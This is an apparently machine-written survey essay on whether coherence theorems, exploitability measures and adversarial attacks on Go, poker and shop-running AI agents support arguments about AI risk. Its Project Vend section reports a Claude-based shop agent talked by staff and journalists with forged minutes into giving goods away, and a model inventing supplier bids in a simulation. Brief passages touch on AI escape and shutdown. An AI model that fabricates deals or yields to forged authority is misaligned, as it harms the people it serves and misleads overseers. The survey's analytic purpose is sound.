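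Shah concludes that coherence alone can't show that an intelligent system has goals in the ordinary sense, the kind that give it reasons to gather resources. He agrees that nobody would build a superintelligent twitching robot, but that is a fact about the people who build AI and can't be derived from theorems about preferences.

One possible repair is to restrict the agent's preferences to states of the world at a single moment, rather than whole histories. This excludes ordinary goals, such as wanting to hike an entire trail rather than be driven to the end of it. It still doesn't make the taxi rider's preferences incoherent, because she returns to Berkeley older and with new memories, so she is never in exactly the same state twice.

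A better repair is to treat two histories as the same outcome if no process likely to shape the agent would favour one over the other. Neither training nor competition would favour one random sequence of twitches over another. No utility function over these coarser outcomes can then single out the sequence that the robot performs, so the claim that optimized agents are coherent has content again. But applying the claim requires knowing what training and competition do favour, and most of the predictions then come from that knowledge. Bales similarly thinks expected utility theory becomes informative only with justified limits on the utility function, and he wonders whether those limits would be more informative than the theory.

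*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but argues that he misses an important connection between coherence and goals. It suggests, roughly, that a system has a goal if treating it as pursuing one is the best way to predict it. A reply in the discussion is that this proves too much, because many people have no better model of their laptop than that it is trying to do something, yet they have no reason to fear that it will take over the world.

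The most useful reply to Shah is Grace (2021), *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Grace agrees that coherence rules out no behaviour. But it can still make some kinds more likely, because an agent's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on ones an observer could invent for it.

In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for evening-only use. The user now pays $6 for what seems to be a worse membership than the $5 one. An observer could say that the program wants that exact sequence of purchases. But if it really wants its user to have money and a good membership, and weighs the two differently each time, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

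Grace expects such changes to be modest and to make agents pursue their goals more effectively. A creature that trades a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a rate of about twelve, and is unlikely to develop a strong preference for one particular sequence of trades. It will also get more of what it wants because it stops undoing its own work.

This argument assumes a system that already has something like preferences and implies that it will pursue them more consistently. It doesn't show that an intelligent system must have preferences. Grace doesn't say exactly what counts as an internal preference, beyond a tendency to favour certain outcomes across many circumstances.

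Nor does anyone know how strong the pressure is. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which Grace is the main author, lists roughly what has to be true before an agent reforms itself:

- It can detect the inconsistency.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough for it to make the problem a priority.
- The prospect of loss motivates it to become consistent. It might instead conclude that losing the money was fine, since each trade was good.
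- It can change its own preferences.

The agent's developer, or another outside party with power over it, could make the change instead. But AI Impacts accepts that the pressure may often be too weak to matter, and Grace notes that humans still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years.

A claim about human opponents can avoid much of the triviality problem if it names what they might take from the system. One such claim is that no human can find a series of trades that reliably empties the system's bank account and gives it nothing in return. This could easily be false, and researchers could test it by letting people try. If someone succeeded, the claim would be false even if the system's trades maximized some invented utility function.

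### If we can't predict the incoherence, should we assume coherence?

Arbital acknowledges that its argument takes one further step, from "we cannot predict specific violations" to "we should reason about the agent as if it were coherent". Yudkowsky hadn't found a relevant case where this step would fail, but he said there might be one.

Suppose a system contradicts itself in 1% of its decisions, independently and with no pattern that a human can find. For any single decision, the best forecast is that it will be consistent. But the chance that it makes 100 decisions without a contradiction is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Someone who treated it as coherent would expect no contradictions and would probably be wrong. An auditor who needs only one contradiction could wait for it to occur.

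A second problem is that an agent can show humans no exploitable inconsistency and still not maximize expected utility. This could be true of an agent that violates continuity, or of one with incomplete preferences and a good memory. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023) speculates, with low confidence, that a single fixed utility function describes humans and other animals badly, and that they instead have many values, each influencing decisions in particular contexts.

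A commenter there expects such agents to resolve the conflicts they notice between things they care about, but not to turn themselves into maximizers, because that would go against their existing values. This seems right about the taxi rider. She can stop riding once she notices the loop, without having to rank every city on Earth. Another commenter objects that such agents might still build maximizers, as humans might. That is possible, but showing that they will takes a separate argument about what they are able and willing to build.

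The step from "unpredictable" to "coherent" is easier to defend as a rule of caution. If a guard's plan depends on an AI falling for a trick he knows about, he is betting that it will overlook something he has noticed. Yudkowsky's argument gives him good reason not to make that bet against a highly optimized system. But it doesn't justify concluding that the system has a single utility function and will protect that function from change, because the guard has learned only that he can't find the system's mistakes.

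## Can resistance to limited opponents be defined precisely?

Yudkowsky's argument and Bales's revision of it both depend on what human opponents can do to a system, but neither includes a way to measure this. Game theorists have a standard measure of how much a player can lose to an opponent who knows its strategy, and that measure is easy to adapt to weaker opponents.

### Exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that such games have a value, which is the average payoff that a player can secure even against the best possible opponent. The exploitability of a strategy is what a best response to it wins beyond that value. In the definition that *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) uses, a strategy σ has

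exploitability(σ) = max u(τ, σ) − *v*

where u(τ, σ) is the average payoff of an opponent who plays τ against σ, the maximum runs over every possible τ, and *v* is the value of the game to the opponent.

Rock-paper-scissors with a $1 stake has a value of zero, because a player who picks each throw a third of the time breaks even on average against anyone. If a player instead picks rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, an opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the games and loses 30%, and so gains an average of 10 cents a game. Always playing rock would gain the opponent nothing, and always playing scissors would lose 10 cents a game. No mixture of the three does better than paper alone, so the player's exploitability is 0.1.

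We can make the measure relative by letting τ range only over some set C of opponents. If C contains only people who always play rock, the player above is not exploitable at all. If C contains every opponent below some limit on computing power, the restricted measure can differ enormously from the ordinary one.

Suppose another player chooses his throws with a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. An opponent who can't tell the sequence from a random one wins nothing on average, but one who has worked out the seed wins every game. This player's ordinary exploitability is therefore about 1, close to the worst possible score, while that of the player who favours rock is only 0.1. Yet the player with the generator is much safer against a person with a laptop, who would notice the other player's preference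 for rock within a few hundred games.

*Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) analyses a simpler game of this kind. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they don't. Playing 1,000 rounds safely takes 1,000 random bits. Suppose a player has only 100 and stretches them to cover all 1,000 rounds by a method the opponent knows. An opponent with unlimited computing power can list all 2¹⁰⁰ sequences the player might produce, cross out those that don't fit the moves so far, and bet on the move that comes next in most of the remaining ones. Every wrong guess removes at least half the list, so she wins at least 0.9 pennies a round on average.

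At a trillion sequences a second, going through the list once would take about 40 billion years, but a cleverer opponent might find a shortcut. Budinich and Fortnow prove that a small supply of random bits is enough against opponents limited to polynomial time (running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem) if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers generally believe that one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) extends the "only if" half of the result to zero-sum games in general. So even in a children's game, the claim that limited opponents can't exploit a player may rest on an unproved assumption about what they can't compute.

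Exploitability is also hard to measure because it requires finding a best response, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes as hard in general. In large games, researchers can train an opponent to approximate the best response, as *Approximate exploitability* (2020) does. The trained opponent's winnings give only a lower bound on exploitability.

Resisting weak opponents also does not always move a player closer to resisting strong ones. Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola (2009), in *A Computational View of Market Efficiency*, call a market efficient with respect to some resources if no strategy using only those resources can make a profit. In their model, traders who remember a fixed number of past observations can change the market by trading, sometimes letting a trader with a longer memory make more money than anyone could have made before those trades. Training an AI system against weak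 opponents might similarly create weaknesses that only stronger opponents can exploit.

### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

The same idea applies to beliefs. The usual betting argument for consistent probabilities sets too high a standard for a reasoner with limited computing power, because a bookmaker can guarantee a profit just by knowing a logical fact that the reasoner hasn't worked out. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, so the laws of probability require anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 to be certain of the digit.

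*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces the all-knowing bookmaker with traders that have limited computing time. Its definition has four parts.

1. Each day the reasoner sets a price for every sentence in a mathematical language. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%.
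2. A slow process publishes proofs. On day *n*, for example, it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters.
3. A trader is a rule that turns the day and the prices so far into orders to buy and sell. It is efficiently computable if the time it needs to work out its orders for day *n* is polynomial in *n*. Its orders must also change gradually as prices change.
4. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. Only the outcomes that the published proofs haven't yet ruled out count as possible.

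Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has never had more than $5 at risk. After 1,000 days the trader is $500 ahead, and its profit keeps growing, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If someone has proved that at least one of two sentences is true, and the sentences are priced at 20 and 30 cents, then buying both costs 50 cents and pays at least $1.

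The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market, and a reasoner that meets it is a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet it. Each day their program combines a growing number of traders into one, giving each a budget. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n*. These gains add up to less than $1 over all time, so no trader in the mixture can make unlimited profits. The requirement that orders change gradually with price guarantees that such prices exist. Without it, a trader could buy whenever a price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, and for some sentences about the market's own prices, no price would prevent that trader from profiting.

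Much of ordinary probability theory follows from this condition. The price of every sentence converges, and the limit is $1 for theorems and $0 for sentences that can be disproved. If one sentence implies another, its limiting price is no higher than the other's. If two sentences can't both be true, the limiting price of "one or the other" is the sum of their limiting prices. Logical inductors also learn patterns before proofs are found. If a fast program generates a list of theorems, the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches $1 as *n* grows, even if its proof is found long after day *n*. If late digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" on day *n* approaches 10 cents.

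But these are all statements about the long run. A trader that takes a billion dollars in the first year and never profits again does not count as exploiting the market, because its gains are bounded. A logical inductor would even remain one if someone replaced its first thousand days of prices with random ones.

There is also no general formula for how long to wait. Suppose a program could give, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence had a proof. We could then determine whether any sentence is provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a margin that the price still missed after the given day. One search would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1. Logicians have shown that no program can determine provability for every sentence, so the supposed program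 cannot exist. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, notes that the theory gives no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for particular tasks.

### From beliefs to choices

A logical inductor sets prices but doesn't decide what to do. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, propose a similar standard for an agent that faces one decision after another. In each round *t* it chooses an option, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward *r*ₜ between 0 and 1. It considers a set of hypotheses, which are programs that each recommend an option and attach a promised reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

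- It doesn't overestimate. If *e*ₜ is its estimate in round *t*, the average of *e*ₜ − *r*ₜ must not stay above zero in the long run.
- It gives every hypothesis a fair trial. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation in some rounds. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

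Suppose that in each round the agent can take a sure payment *x* or bet on a remote binary digit of π, which pays 1 or 0. One hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises a reward of *x*. The payment always delivers that reward, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least *x*. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, the bet pays 0.5 on average, so the estimate must eventually be at least 0.49 too. Hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on raise this minimum towards 0.5. Since the agent may not overestimate, it has to earn about as much as the better of the two options. To do so, it must learn to bet when *x* is below one half and take the payment when *x* is above.

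Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. The hypothesis with the highest bid controls the agent for one round, pays its bid and collects the reward. Hypotheses that bid more than they earn run out of money, although small allowances let them bid again later.

Their theorems include a form of protection from exploitation. If one option in each round gives at least a certain reward, and the agent can efficiently identify both the option and that amount, then in the long run the agent gets at least that much on average. This holds even against an opponent who predicts the agent perfectly. Suppose option A gives a reward of 0.5, while option B gives 1 if the agent's program would choose A and 0 if it would choose B. The agent can never get the 1, and it learns to choose A.

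The protection depends on there being a safe option, and rock-paper-scissors has none, because an opponent who foresees a throw can beat it. When two of these agents play each other, the theory guarantees each only what it could secure with a single move that its opponent knew in advance. In rock-paper-scissors, that guarantee allows an agent to lose every game. One of the theorems implies that two such agents could settle into a pattern in which one loses about 99 games in 100. That agent could break even by choosing its throws with a die, but the criterion doesn't require an agent to make good use of randomness.

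### How far the theorems support the informal argument

Logical induction is a serious candidate for the theory of mathematical probabilities that Yudkowsky's ambitious version was missing. It is also a counterexample to the objection that nothing precise is left once we give up perfect coherence.

The theorems also support the emphasis on relative ability. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, except in trivial cases, an agent that fairly tests every hypothesis computable within some time limit must take longer than that limit. But it needs only slightly more time, by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. In principle, an agent with unlimited time to learn can therefore meet the standard with slightly more computing power than the hypotheses it tests require.

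Real AI systems lack the unlimited time and other advantages that the proofs rely on. The program that Garrabrant and colleagues describe works through a list that eventually includes every efficient trader, and it can compute how the traders on its list would respond to any prices before it sets them. They say it has "abysmal runtime" and isn't meant for practical use. Developers train a neural network on a finite set of tasks and often stop changing it before the public starts looking for its weaknesses. Neither theory shows that such training would produce a system that meets either criterion.

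Human opponents also differ from the ones in the theorems, whose only limit is computing time. A thief who copies the seed of a pseudorandom generator from a hard drive can win every game with hardly any computation. A useful standard would have to limit what the opponents know and can access, and cap how much they could win by a certain date.

Even a system that met both criteria need not have a lasting goal. A logical inductor has no preferences. The agents described by Oesterheld and colleagues pursue only the reward from the current round. If each ride gave the taxi rider more reward than staying put, she could circle the three cities until her money ran out without violating their criterion. For the same reason, one of these agents would have no reason to refuse to be switched off tomorrow if agreeing earned it slightly more reward today.

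## Can humans still exploit systems that outperform them?

A human opponent of an AI system may have little computing power but be able to practise on a copy of the system. Another may have no copy but plenty of time to talk to it. Experiments are needed to find out how much such people can do, and the most thorough ones have used the board game Go, which programs play far better than any human.

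### The attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned the game by playing against itself. It searches ahead before each move, and the number of steps (called visits) in this search determines how strongly it plays.

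The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training, it could also run KataGo's neural network on any position and see the output, but it could not see the network's weights. KataGo stayed fixed while the adversary learned. When searching ahead, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas an ordinary Go program assumes that its opponent plays as it does. The adversary started from random play and would have lost every game against the full program, so Wang and colleagues first matched it with early, weak versions of KataGo. As it began to win, they switched to later versions and then to versions that searched more.

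The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. After training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, the adversary won 99.9% of games. Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it couldn't pass too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched KataGo.

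Another adversary, trained against the patched version of KataGo, found a deeper flaw. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

This "cyclic" attack won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting that Wang and colleagues judge much stronger than the best humans. It won 97.3% against the unpatched program at the same setting. More search helped KataGo, but the attack still won 82% of games against the unpatched program at a million visits and 72% at ten million, where one move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer. These last two win rates come from 50 games each, so the true rate at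 ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

Wang and colleagues' adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. The adversary's training rewarded it only for beating KataGo, so it learned to reach positions that KataGo misjudges and learned little else about Go. A human who notices that the ring of stones is in danger will save it and win easily. The adversary is therefore not simply a better Go program than KataGo.

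Humans can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, with no help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a lead that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several other leading programs. KataGo is therefore superhuman at Go but not efficient relative to humans, because people can predict what kind of position it will misplay.

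### Why the defences failed

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it to fix the flaw by starting 0.08% of its practice games from cyclic positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the same attack.

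Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was the developers' own method, with at least seven more months of training and more positions. The second was a nine-round arms race in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. For the third, they trained a new Go program that used a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. They trained fresh adversaries against each resulting program.

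| Defence | Attack | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from cyclic positions, to December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from cyclic positions, to December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from cyclic positions, to May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, by the last adversary in the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, by an adversary from outside the race | 512 | 81% |
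| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, by an adversary from outside the race | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The adversary that found this attack used 6% as much computation as KataGo's training.

The defences did help. After the arms race, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. The adversary from outside the arms race, which won 81% of games at 512 visits, made almost no progress against deeper search. Finding the attacks also took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them.

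But KataGo had to learn each variation almost separately. Human players find the variations hard to tell apart and equally easy to stop, and an expert can teach a novice the defence. KataGo's developer had suggested that the fault lay in its type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Such a network might have learned a local test of whether a group is safe that fails on large rings. The result with the vision transformer is evidence against this. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that trains only against itself may never face an opponent that tries the trick.

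Yudkowsky's argument about coherence assumes that optimization will remove a mistake that hurts performance if humans can predict it, because such a mistake is easy to find. KataGo is a problem for that premise because years of self-play didn't uncover its mistake, and after humans pointed it out, training on examples removed only the versions those examples covered. Yudkowsky could reply that self-play on a single game isn't the strong and general optimization he had in mind, and that a system able to reason about its own defeats would do better. That may be right, but the argument would then depend on how a system learns as well as on how well it performs.

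The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, and it is unclear whether current networks share the flaw. Finding such flaws may also be getting easier. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that searches for situations in which a game-playing agent fails, without training an adversary.

### Poker programs and the worst-case opponent

Unlike Go, poker hides information from the players, and poker researchers have worried about exploitability for much longer than Go researchers have. In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players hold private cards and can bet almost any amount, which gives the game more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Until about 2016, the best programs solved a much smaller game that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes, then used that solution in the real game.

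In the 2016 computer poker championship, the top three programs beat one another by less than 2.4 big blinds per 100 hands. (The big blind is a forced opening bet, and professionals regard winning 5 per 100 hands as a good rate.) *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) examines how much such programs would lose to an opponent who knew their strategies.

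The method, local best response, starts by treating all of the program's possible hands as equally likely. Each time the program acts, the method looks up how often the program would take that action with each hand and adjusts the probabilities. If the program would raise 90% of the time with one hand and 10% of the time with another, a raise makes the first hand nine times as likely as the second. The method then picks the action with the highest expected winnings, on the crude assumption that nobody will bet again.

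This simple opponent beat each of the four championship programs tested by more than 318 big blinds per 100 hands. A player who folds every hand loses only 75. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) attributes these losses to the way the programs convert real bets into the few sizes they can handle, but Lisý and Bowling found that treating different hands as identical contributed more to the losses.

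But these programs weren't superhuman. Claudico, a program of the same general kind, lost to a team of professionals in 2015. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports the first real test of a stronger design, in which the program played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals. The table gives all results in big blinds per 100 hands.

| Player | Loss to local best response | Result against professionals |
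|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 75 | – |
| Act1 (2016) | 330 | – |
| Slumbot (2016) | 402 | – |
| Hyperborean (2014) | 479 | – |
| Claudico (2015) | – | Lost 9 |
| DeepStack (2016) | None found | Won 49 |

DeepStack differs from KataGo in what its designers were aiming for. They set out to make it hard to exploit, by solving afresh the situation it actually faces at each decision. Moravčík and colleagues prove that the exploitability of this method is less than

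k₁ε + k₂/√T

where ε is the largest error in the neural network's estimates of how a hand will turn out, T is the number of rounds of calculation, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. More accurate estimates and more calculation therefore bring the program closer to being unexploitable. The version that played the professionals considered only a few bet sizes to save time, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover it.

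Local best response lost to DeepStack by more than 35 big blinds per 100 hands, but this doesn't prove that DeepStack has no weakness. In one of Lisý and Bowling's tests, the method lost by 54 big blinds per 100 hands to a program that a perfect opponent using the same bet sizes would have beaten by 9. Still, the poker results suggest that a program can be both stronger than professionals and much harder to exploit than its predecessors if its designers aim for both. Wang and colleagues mention related methods as a possible remedy for Go, though the poker technique is hard to scale to games with so many positions.

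### Language models that run shops

In *Project Vend*, the AI company Anthropic let a version of its language model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in early 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over a chat system. Customers could try to exploit it without any technical tools, for example by asking for a discount. Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't have hired Claudius, so the experiment can't show whether people can exploit an agent that outperforms them, but it does help to show whether better models are harder to exploit.

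Customers talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. It also lost money through its own mistakes, such as telling people to pay into an account that didn't exist and turning down $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sells online for $15. Customers and its own mistakes both contributed to its worst loss, when staff started a craze for metal cubes as a joke and Claudius bought many of them and priced them below cost without checking.

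A second report, also called *Project Vend* (2025), covers the months in which Anthropic switched to newer versions of Claude, gave Claudius better tools, made it research every price before quoting one, and added a second agent as its manager. Discounts fell by about 80%, and loss-making weeks almost disappeared. The better models weren't the only reason, because Anthropic counts the mandatory price checks among the most effective changes and says that staff had grown tired of haggling. Staff had moved on to other tricks. One employee persuaded Claudius, with no evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the manager, and Claudius ended up announcing that a human colleague was the new chief executive.

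Anthropic then handed the shop to the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*. One journalist invented a company rule and told Claudius that it was breaking the rule and had to stop charging. Claudius cut every price to zero, according to FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025). Another journalist forged company papers and board minutes, according to the *Journal*'s account in the Greek newspaper To Vima. The minutes suspended the manager's powers and all for-profit sales, and the two agents gave everything away again. Anthropic and its partner, Andon Labs, thought the model might have faltered because so much conversation had accumulated in its memory. After three weeks the shop had lost more than $1,000, as Toohey (2025) reports in *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering*.

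Andon Labs also runs a simulated version, Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a vending business for a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the second edition includes suppliers that try to take advantage of the agent. Newer models now do some cheating themselves. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing bids from suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that an earlier model behaved better and earned less. A record profit in a simulation doesn't show that the agent could withstand a newsroom full of people with forged documents, so the newsroom test needs repeating with the newer models.

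### When is an exploit any use?

Critics of the AI-risk arguments say that a system can outperform humans in normal play and still be exploitable, and the exploits found against the Go program KataGo show that they are right. Defenders can accept this and still doubt that such exploits would help anyone in a real conflict, because the people who found them had machine search and unlimited practice against a target that never changed.

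The flaw in KataGo, the Go program, was hard to find. Training the cyclic adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo itself, equivalent to about six years on a single graphics processor. Go players had studied KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had used the flaw before. The poker method needs the program's exact probabilities for every possible hand. A system that kept learning from its defeats would be harder to exploit, and Tseng and colleagues propose this as one remedy.

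But only the first discoverer has to do the search. Pelrine needed just the game records, and players have beaten FineArt, whose code is secret, with a method that came from attacking an open program. The journalists had no copy of Claudius to practise on and found their exploits by talking to it. Developers have better access than any of them, because they can copy their own system, freeze it and attack it thousands of times. If the system escaped their control, they could still practise on the copy they had kept, but the results would be reliable only if the escaped version hadn't changed much.

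Defenders also point out that an exploitable system can win most of its contests. If one opponent in a thousand knows the cyclic attack and wins 90% of the time with it, KataGo loses fewer than one game in a thousand to it. A business could tolerate that loss rate, and Anthropic remarks that an AI needn't be perfect to be adopted if it can compete with human performance at a lower cost. Losses become more common when opponents seek out the weakness, as the journalists did, because people who hear that a shop gives things away can return and bring others.

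The number of attempts humans get also matters. The strongest attack on the version of KataGo produced by the arms race wins 42% of games against deep search. Testers who can try it five times, with independent results, have a 93% chance of at least one success, so they will probably discover the weakness. But people who have to stop a system on the first attempt would fail more often than not.

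## What must training produce in a capable agent, according to theory?

KataGo's flaw remained after years of training, so strong selection can leave a serious weakness in place. But arguments about AI risk need to claim that a capable system must have certain strengths, such as knowledge of how the world works or persistence towards a goal. If that is right, training for capability will produce those strengths whether or not developers want them, and nobody has to assume an ideal agent.

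### Will powerful agents be strongly optimized?

The usual starting point is Yudkowsky's claim that powerful agents will have undergone strong, general optimization. He gave this a probability of 75%. Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* argues that the practical ways of building a powerful agent tend to involve a great deal of optimization, and that a powerful agent would go on to optimize itself. Either argument would be enough on its own, so the claim can be likely even if neither is very strong. If each independently had a 50% chance of being right, the claim would have a 75% chance of being true.

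His exception holds only if neither argument applies to a system of known algorithms that can't rewrite itself. According to Arbital, the second argument will probably be harder to avoid, because somebody would have to make the system accept limits on itself or enforce them from outside.

The claim is hard to assess because "optimized" is vague. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find the shortest route through a network, is a known algorithm but already highly optimized, so on a loose reading even the exception counts as optimized. The claim is then close to certain, since nobody is likely to build a powerful agent by accident. On a strict reading, the optimization must shape every trait that matters, and KataGo is a reason to doubt the claim. It would be more useful to know which traits optimization for capability must produce.

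### Selection theorems

In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth (2021) proposed looking for mathematical results of this kind. A selection theorem is a result about which agents a process such as natural selection, training or market profit will favour in a broad class of environments. In its simplest form, it shows that anything that passes a certain test must have a certain structure.

Some selection theorems prove less than this. They show only that an agent without the structure does worse than some alternative, so they give us reason to expect the structure only if the selection process finds that alternative. Wentworth puts the coherence theorems in this group, though Thornley, as we saw, denies that they prove even that much. Wentworth accepts that they fit real agents badly, partly because they assume that choices come as ready-made bets.

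The good regulator theorem of 1970 does not prove that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it, although people often cite it as proof, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*. The theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a fixed rule from states to actions. The theorem's interpreters call that rule a model, even though it could prescribe the same action in every state.

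### The world-model theorem

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove a stronger result. Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* with some fixed probability. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. They define a world model as a set of estimates of all these probabilities with a known limit on the error.

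The agent receives a goal and chooses actions based on that goal and what has happened so far. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between sequences, where completing any one of them achieves the goal. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

The agent does not have to be optimal. It only has to satisfy a regret bound, which limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth *n*,

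P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent succeeds)

where δ is the failure rate. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would reach a goal half the time, this agent must reach it at least 40% of the time. Nothing here requires consistent preferences or any other axiom of rationality.

The theorem states that anyone who knows how such an agent would act, for any goal and history, can work out a world model. If *p* is the true probability of a transition, the estimate is wrong by at most

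√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

for any *n* above 1. The table gives this limit for a transition that happens half the time.

| Goal depth *n* | δ = 0 (never worse than the best agent) | δ = 0.5 (at least half its success rate) | δ = 0.9 (at least a tenth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 5,001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 501 must therefore contain as good a model, by this measure, as a perfect agent limited to depth 51. For any δ below 1, requiring deep enough goals can make the error arbitrarily small.

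### A worked case

The proof relies on having the agent make a bet. Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a gate 70% of the time. Its goal is to press the button ten times, returning to it after each press, and to satisfy one of two conditions: the gate opens at most *r* times, or more than *r* times. The robot's first move commits it to one condition.

An observer asks the robot about each value of *r* from 0 to 10 and looks only at the first move. When *r* is 6, "more than 6" succeeds 65% of the time, so the best robot chooses it. When *r* is 7, "at most 7" succeeds 62% of the time, so the best robot switches. The observer can infer from that switch that the gate opens between about 65% and 74% of the time, without seeing the robot press the button.

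Now suppose δ is 0.5. The robot may choose wrongly when *r* is 6 or 7, because the worse option still succeeds more than half as often as the better one. It can't choose wrongly when *r* is 5 or 8, where the options succeed about 15% and 85% of the time. The switch can therefore come one step early or late, which makes the estimate less precise but still informative. With more presses, the same error matters less.

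This also explains why the agent needn't handle every conceivable goal. The proof uses only a small set of either-or goals like these.

### Short goals and the experiments

The result fails for agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that is optimal for every one-step goal may still reveal nothing about the probabilities. If the robot has two buttons and wants the gate open after one press, it only needs to know which button is more likely to open it, not how often either works.

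So optimality is neither necessary nor sufficient for a world model. A perfect agent with one-step goals doesn't need one, but an agent that can achieve long and varied goals does, even if it often fails. This is the clearest case in the theory where a conclusion people wanted to draw from ideal rationality follows from a weaker premise.

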